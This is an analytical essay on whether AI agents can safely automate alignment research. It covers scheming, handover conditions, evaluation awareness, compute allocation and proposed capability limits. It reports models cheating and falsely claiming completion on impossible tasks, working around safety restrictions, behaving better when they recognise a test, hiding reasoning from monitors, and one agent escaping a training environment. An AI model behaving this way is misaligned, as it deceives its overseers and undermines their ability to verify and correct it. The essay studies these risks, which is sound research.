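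A scheming agent, meaning one with a hidden goal, could sabotage the research meant to make its successor safe, but the evidence that current models have such goals is weak. In the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found agents that cheated and deceived on hard tasks, but it did not conclude that they had coherent long-term goals, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR nevertheless judged in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge. An agent doesn't need a long-term goal to do something like that, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to finish a task.

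Researchers can also plant a goal in a model and observe how it behaves. For *AutoHoney*, a team at Google DeepMind gave models goals that conflicted with their work and placed honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to pursue those goals, in real software projects. Even a goal as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. These results show how models behave once they have such a goal, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

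Carlsmith sees three ways to automate alignment research despite the danger of scheming. Scheming may not arise in the systems developers want to use, developers may detect or prevent it, or they may get good research even from a scheming AI. He finds the last option "quite scary", because people would have to evaluate the research very well without trusting the AI that produced it. A scheming AI could also withhold its best ideas, and reviewers can only assess the work it submits. Fixing the scoring does little to solve these problems. Developers need measures that work without the AI's cooperation, such as limiting its access, having unrelated models monitor it and examining its internal activity.

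### Whether the plan is circular

Yudkowsky objected that relying on an AI to do alignment research is circular, because developers have reason to believe its research only if they can tell whether it is aligned, and if they can tell that, they hardly need the research.

The usual reply is that the first automated researcher only has to be trustworthy enough for limited work that people can check. Carlsmith points out that people take a similar route for granted in capabilities research, where nobody expects humans to build superintelligence directly. He also distinguishes automating the research from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring its safety or quality. A company could automate a great deal before reaching that point.

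This answers the objection in principle, because checking can replace trust. A proof that passes Lean's checks is valid whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. But the reply covers only research that people can check, which excludes many of the judgements in a safety assessment. The less people can check, the more they have to trust the agent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that, at a minimum, the first agent in the chain must not be scheming. People have to establish that without help from an agent they already trust.

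Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as the best humans, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. Getting such a system to do that research for people is probably harder than making it capable enough.

### Clymer's conditions for handing over

In February 2025, Joshua Clymer tried to set out when developers could safely stop relying on human oversight. By his definition, a company has stopped relying on it once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. A company can reach this point without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day while a researcher still presses the "approve" button. In an eight-hour day, that researcher would have less than three seconds for each task.

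Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention to alarms, so Clymer asks whether replacing them with AI would make the situation safer. He considers it safer if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every way that matters for the job.

Developers could test an AI system's capability much as employers do, through conversation, trial work and a track record. To create a track record, they could train a model without any AI safety research from 2024 and see whether it rediscovers the results. Current models don't appear to be capable enough. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

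Clymer expects trust to be harder to establish. He calls a system trustworthy if it is about as safe as it appears in tests. His main argument is that safe behaviour usually carries over to similar tasks, so agents that behave well in realistic tests will probably behave well on the job. A sudden change for the worse would suggest that someone had tampered with the model or that the model had been faking good behaviour, so developers have to rule out faking.

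No test can resemble years of research, so Clymer would have the agents keep testing one another as their work gets harder. Agents that start out safe should try to stay safe. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back after a small push but falls out after a large one. He says he doesn't know whether the comparison holds in practice. The agents also need different weaknesses. If they are all copies of one model, a single persuasive idea could change the values of every agent, leaving none to notice.

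He offers three further arguments as support:

- **Control.** Even agents that dislike their situation may fail to organise against it. Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power in Romania for nearly a decade although most people, including much of the army, hated him. But copies of one model may predict each other's behaviour better than Romanians could.
- **Diminishing returns.** Agents working under supervision could study whether to hand over until more human-led research would hardly change the answer. People would sample the records and ask, for instance, whether the agents had considered a particular objection.
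- **Incentives.** Developers could promise agents a share of AI's benefits, or reward them for catching misaligned colleagues.

Since Clymer compares AI only with human oversight, a developer could meet both conditions and still face a high risk of disaster. He accepts this and says he is not trying to estimate absolute risk. The comparison is useful to a company that is going ahead anyway, but a company can't use it to decide whether to go ahead. Clymer expected that within a couple of years, developers would be able to make strong arguments for handing over. Nearly two years later, the capability condition remains unmet, and ruling out faking has become harder.

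### Ten safety assessments in a row

Clymer would reach superintelligence by repeating the handover, and each step needs a new safety assessment. If each assessment is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

P(all *n* assessments are right) = *p*ⁿ

| Each assessment is right | 5 in a row | 10 in a row | 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
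| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Nobody knows the value of *p*. Even telling 95% from 99% would take at least dozens of past assessments that people had confirmed as right or wrong by other means.

A wrong assessment does the most harm when it clears a misaligned system. Suppose one new system in five is misaligned, and assessors miss one in four of those. Then 5% of new systems are misaligned but cleared. Halving both rates, through better training and better tests, reduces this to 1.25% and raises the chance of clearing no misaligned system in ten generations from 60% to 88%. A company raises the risk again if it keeps retraining a rejected system until it passes, because assessors could miss the problem on each new attempt. It may also end up selecting for systems that are good at passing.

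Correcting errors between generations would help a great deal. If each assessment has a 5% chance of being wrong, but researchers find and fix four out of five mistakes before the next handover, the chance of an uncorrected mistake falls to 1% per generation and the ten-generation figure returns to 90%. How realistic this is depends on the kind of fault. A new system that makes honest errors, or takes shortcuts on its own tasks, may still help find a bug in the test it passed, but a scheming system has a reason to prevent researchers from correcting the mistake that let it through.

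If all ten assessments rely on one assumption with a 5% chance of being false, and nothing else can go wrong, all ten are right 95% of the time, compared with about 60% if each had an independent 5% chance of being wrong. But in the remaining 5% of cases every assessment is wrong, so no later generation corrects the earlier ones. Using independent methods makes at least one mistake more likely, but gives more chances to notice it.

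The error rate may also rise along the chain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that more capable agents produce work that is harder to evaluate and have more ways of being misaligned. If the new system will do alignment research, assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next system. Developers could take fewer, larger steps, but five steps are more reliable than ten that are each right 95% of the time only if each of the five is right more than about 90% of the time.

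Outside reviewers are already one source of correction. Anthropic reports that external evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught its models' recent security incidents. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because those incidents made it less certain.

Reviewers need enough access to find such problems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. A review of this kind can find faults in the developer's reasoning, but it will rarely reveal facts the developer missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers, who work at METR, expect different terms in future.

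### How honest models are at work

In spring 2026 tests on impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completion 29% of the time. The only honest response to an impossible task is to report failure. Such tasks tempt models to cheat, so these rates overstate how often the models cheat in ordinary work.

Later results are better in some respects. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier Claude models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than recent models, and more willing to say something it knew was false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. Anthropic also monitored its internal use of the model and found cases where it worked around safety restrictions, always to complete a user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost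 100 cases in every million.

For the newest model, Fable 5.2, peralice reports a cheating rate of about 10% across a benchmark of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best. The tasks differ from those in the spring tests, so these figures don't measure how much honesty has improved since then. In some of the remaining cases, which at first looked like grader mistakes, the model had described its solution as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. This is a serious fault in research because most readers see only the written account. On tasks with weak graders but no obvious trap, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit flaws about as often as Opus 5.5. The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

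Automated researchers also work with other agents and on very long tasks, which these tests barely cover. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit of Mythos 5.1 included relatively few situations of either kind.

### When models recognise the test

A low rate of cheating on honeypots is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. To test this, peralice added one line to a honeypot task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

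Models can increasingly recognise tests, even though most aren't labelled as such. In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot. A model with this skill could work normally on capability tests and take special care only on alignment tests.

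A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a scheming model misbehaves in 20% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in none of those it recognises. If it recognises none of 20 tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all (0.8²⁰), so a clean record is strong evidence of safety. If it recognises 15, the chance rises to 33%. If it recognises all 20, it always passes, so a clean record is no evidence of safety.

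A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, as Fable 5.1's figures show, but some models do. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In the *AutoHoney* experiments, this awareness usually suppressed scheming, although some models schemed even when they recognised the test. Good results are therefore more likely to overstate a model's safety than to understate it, but bad results are still informative.

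Anthropic looks for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity as well as in its writing. An AI investigator that can read this activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far the awareness shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit scores for the effect.

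One way to measure the effect is to suppress the internal signal and rerun the test. Anthropic's interpretability researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests. With the signal partly suppressed, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The method is promising, but it depends on finding the right signal and suppressing enough of it.

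Developers can also monitor models during real work, where there is no test for them to recognise. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance or long-term strategic deception. In separate tests, however, the model was among the most capable Anthropic had examined at completing covert side tasks undetected and controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. The company takes this as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

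## Whether safety research speeds up as much as AI development

Premise 5 of the case for automation is that enough AI labour goes to safety soon enough. AI systems could do honest safety research that people can check and still finish too late, if AI speeds up the development of dangerous systems more than it speeds up safety research.

### How much research gets done in time

Suppose that at the old pace, dangerous capability is four years away and alignment needs 20 years of work. Without AI, researchers would complete four of those 20 years in time. Now let AI make development *d* times faster and safety research *s* times faster. The dangerous system arrives after 4/*d* years, and each of those years yields *s* years' worth of research, so

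alignment work done in time = 4 × *s*/*d*

If AI doubles the speed of development and quadruples that of safety research, the dangerous system is two years away, and researchers complete eight of the 20 years of safety work before it arrives. If development then halts for three years, they can complete the other 12, because safety research continues at four times its old pace. In general, the halt has to last 20/*s* − 4/*d* years, where *s* and *d* are the factors by which AI speeds up safety research and development.

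| Speed of development | Speed of safety research | Years until danger | Years of alignment work done by then | Halt needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 4 | 4 | 16 years |
| 2× | 2× | 2 | 4 | 8 years |
| 2× | 4× | 2 | 8 | 3 years |
| 2× | 10× | 2 | 20 | none |
| 4× | 2× | 1 | 2 | 9 years |

If AI speeds up safety research and AI development equally, researchers still finish the same amount of safety work before developers build the systems that need it. But if both go twice as fast, developers would only need to pause for half as long while researchers finish the rest. An equal speedup therefore helps only if developers are willing to pause.

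*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that the doubled speed of AI development in this example is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic. METR gave no such estimate for safety research, which would have to go ten times faster in this example to finish in time without a halt to AI development. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if the work AI can't accelerate, such as human judgement, took up less than a tenth of the total time before AI sped up the rest.

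### Why capabilities research may gain more

Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation favours capabilities research over safety research because capabilities results are easier to score, verify and train on. For example, a coding benchmark scores an agent after every attempt, and the agent can use the score to improve.

Alignment is harder to score than capabilities, and a model can fake it. A misaligned model can behave well whenever it recognises a test, whereas a weak programmer can't pass a good coding test by pretending to be skilled. Lermen adds that alignment researchers face conceptual questions that don't arise in capabilities research, such as what a system should do when it gets conflicting instructions from the people it answers to.

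Lermen argues that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, but doesn't measure the speed of either. The two fields also differ only in degree, since both include some work that is easy to score and some that isn't. Anthropic's automated researchers made rapid progress on alignment failures that had benchmarks. Capabilities researchers make decisions that are hard to score, such as which large experiment to run, and models sometimes cheat on coding tests. The danger is that the measurable part of capabilities research may be enough to produce a dangerous system, while the measurable part of alignment research isn't enough to make it safe.

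Human checking could widen the gap between safety research and AI development. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people working full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of that. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, by 2030 the agents would write about a million times as much as those people could read.

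If an AI agent finds a cheaper way to train a model, people can test it in the next training run without reading most of what the agent wrote along the way. A safety result depends more on how the agent obtained it, so people have to read more of the record. AI could summarise the record for them, but Lermen points out that this requires a reliable, aligned overseer, which is itself one of the goals of alignment research.

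Carlsmith pointed out that capabilities researchers can also retry after a failure, while a serious enough alignment failure could be permanent. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai added that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by an objective measure such as revenue, but people must rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment.

Suppose each idea has a 50% chance of working. A capabilities team that can try five ideas, one after another, has a 97% chance of at least one success. A team deciding whether to release a system that could take over gets only one attempt. To be equally likely to succeed, it must be 97% sure before release, and reaching that confidence takes time.

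Dai concluded that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment would close the gap, and society would need laws or norms to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible. But the argument applies mainly to the last step, because most alignment work consists of experiments on weaker models, which researchers can repeat as often as they like.

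### Safety research that speeds up development

Some alignment research, such as training on human feedback, has made AI more capable as well as safer. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* predicts that this will happen again with automated researchers. A company that wants useful research from AI agents has to stop them from gaming its evaluations, so better methods of judging their work will help it automate capabilities research too.

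In the example, suppose the work that makes safety research four times faster also makes development three times faster instead of twice as fast. Researchers then complete 5.3 years of alignment work in time instead of eight, which is still more than the four years they would have completed without AI. A spillover cancels the entire benefit only if development speeds up by as large a factor as safety research does.

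The need to judge research could also slow capabilities research. The essay argues that the first automated researchers will probably be poor at deceiving their evaluators, and that a company will find misaligned ones useless. If aligning them proves very hard, everyone gets more time. This is less reassuring for capabilities tasks that can be scored well automatically, since a company can get useful results on those tasks from an agent it doesn't trust.

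Researchers can try to choose work that helps future systems but does little for current ones. The essay recommends building alignment benchmarks that automated researchers could later optimise against, which would give safety research scores like those capabilities research already has. The benchmarks would have to withstand agents looking for loopholes, and the essay acknowledges that checking whether a system has cheated on a hard problem is close to the alignment problem itself.

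### What developers spend on safety

Developers can change how much safety research speeds up relative to AI development, because they decide how much AI labour and computing power safety research receives. There is little public data on these allocations. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI used about 12%.

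The 6% is one company's estimate of its own spending in a single week, so it doesn't show a trend. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of development. It also plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor the figures.

By comparison, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a 20% share. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These are shares of different totals, but 6% is low by either standard.

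Companies also spend computing power on monitoring their existing models. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring can prevent harm now, but most of that spending doesn't go towards learning how to align later systems.

Even if safety research keeps a constant share of computing power, it gets more every year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the total grows fourfold a year, safety's computing power does too, but so does the computing power for everything else, so the ratio between them stays the same.

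Raising safety's share of computing power can improve the ratio while slowing other research only slightly. The economist Gan uses a model in which the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its computing power, so halving the computing power reduces the pace only to 71% of what it was. If safety research responds in the same way, and a 6% share produced the speeds in the example, doubling the share to 12% would take about 6% of the computing power away from other research and slow it by 3%, but make safety research 41% faster.

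| Safety's share of research compute | Speed of safety research | Speed of development | Years of alignment work done in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4.0× | 2.0× | 8.0 |
| 12% | 5.7× | 1.9× | 11.7 |
| 20% | 7.3× | 1.8× | 15.8 |
| 33% | 9.4× | 1.7× | 22.4 |

At a one-third share, researchers finish all 20 years of work without a halt. But the square root is only a guess for safety research, and probably an optimistic one. If researchers are short of good ideas or people who can judge results, extra chips will add much less.

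Some safety research needs little computing power. In Anthropic's August study, agents trained each small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and conceptual research needs only enough computing power to run the agents. Such work gains more from extra labour. In Greenblatt's formula for capabilities research, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times faster if computing power for experiments stays the same. With an exponent of 0.8, which some kinds of safety research might have, the same increase would make progress 6.3 times faster. However, conceptual research is also the hardest kind for people to check, so the work that speeds up most may also produce the least reliable results.

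### Who gives up the computing power

Extra computing power for safety has to come from capabilities research or from serving customers. Gan compares these two sources for a company that uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Taking it from customers lets development continue on schedule. Taking it from capabilities research slows development, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. But people also spend longer using models at each dangerous level, which adds risk.

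Gan assumes that a company developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety work early lowers this to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumed risks, so they don't measure how dangerous AI is, but they illustrate how much a company might reduce the risk without delaying development.

Early spending does better in this model because knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that comes afterwards. Gan notes an exception if safety research quickly becomes more productive. People who plan to automate alignment research expect this to happen, since later AI systems should be much better researchers than today's. It may then be worth saving some computing power for those systems, provided the company does use it for safety later.

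Competition makes it hard to count on safety research keeping pace with AI development. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. If one company alone moves a third of its research to safety, it risks losing its lead to a competitor that doesn't.

### Agreed limits on capability

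A halt is more useful after AI has sped up safety research. In the example, a one-year halt allows one year of alignment work at the old pace, but it allows the equivalent of four years once safety research is four times faster. Finnveden suggests that how well people end up understanding alignment may depend less on work done in advance than on whether developers slow down near the end. That may in turn depend on agreements they have already made.

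On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such an agreement in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI labs would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability and could loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

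OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. The pause shows that a company can stop for a while on its own, but not that it would stay stopped for years while its competitors caught up.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of text, and that later techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. He published OpenAI's scores to encourage other companies to do the same.

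Perplexity scores can also miss large improvements in AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through training that came after the prediction stage, so a limit set at GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

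Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. They may not follow it, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into other ways of improving models.

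Even halving the speed of AI development would make a large difference in the example. Development would return to its old pace, and researchers would complete 16 of the 20 years of alignment work before the dangerous system arrived. A one-year halt would then be enough to finish the remaining four years of work.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's scores on an equivalent measure and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called the measure an excellent research tool, but argued that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The push towards reinforcement learning is also a safety concern, since heavy reinforcement learning seemed to make models less aligned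 in early 2025.

The two companies agree that development may need to slow down but disagree about how to measure it. Another option is to limit what companies use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a plan in which companies would log every job their chips run and publish the totals. In one example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. By the square-root rule, development would slow to about 55% of its previous speed.

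Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would still need a rule for telling capabilities research from safety research. Training on human feedback was both, so some work will always be hard to classify, and a company under a cap would have good reason to call such work safety research.

### Choosing research that pays off in time

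OpenAI's first limit would depend on people being able to monitor models, which is becoming harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, people have to look inside the network to see what the models are doing.

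This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, has changed its priorities. Its main goal used to be a complete explanation of how neural networks work, built from parts that people can understand. On 3 December the team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. It wants to detect bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and to find out why models misbehave.

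Completely explaining a model's internal activity has proved difficult, but translating it into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, including a plan to measure progress by experiment.

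The change makes sense if dangerous systems may arrive within a few years, because research that takes ten years would come too late to help align them. It also moves interpretability towards problems with quicker feedback, which automated researchers should be better at. But a tool for catching today's misbehaviour may not work on a much more capable model, and would then contribute little to the 20 years of alignment work in the example. Automated researchers might eventually take up the search for a complete explanation, but people would still have to judge whether the explanation was right.
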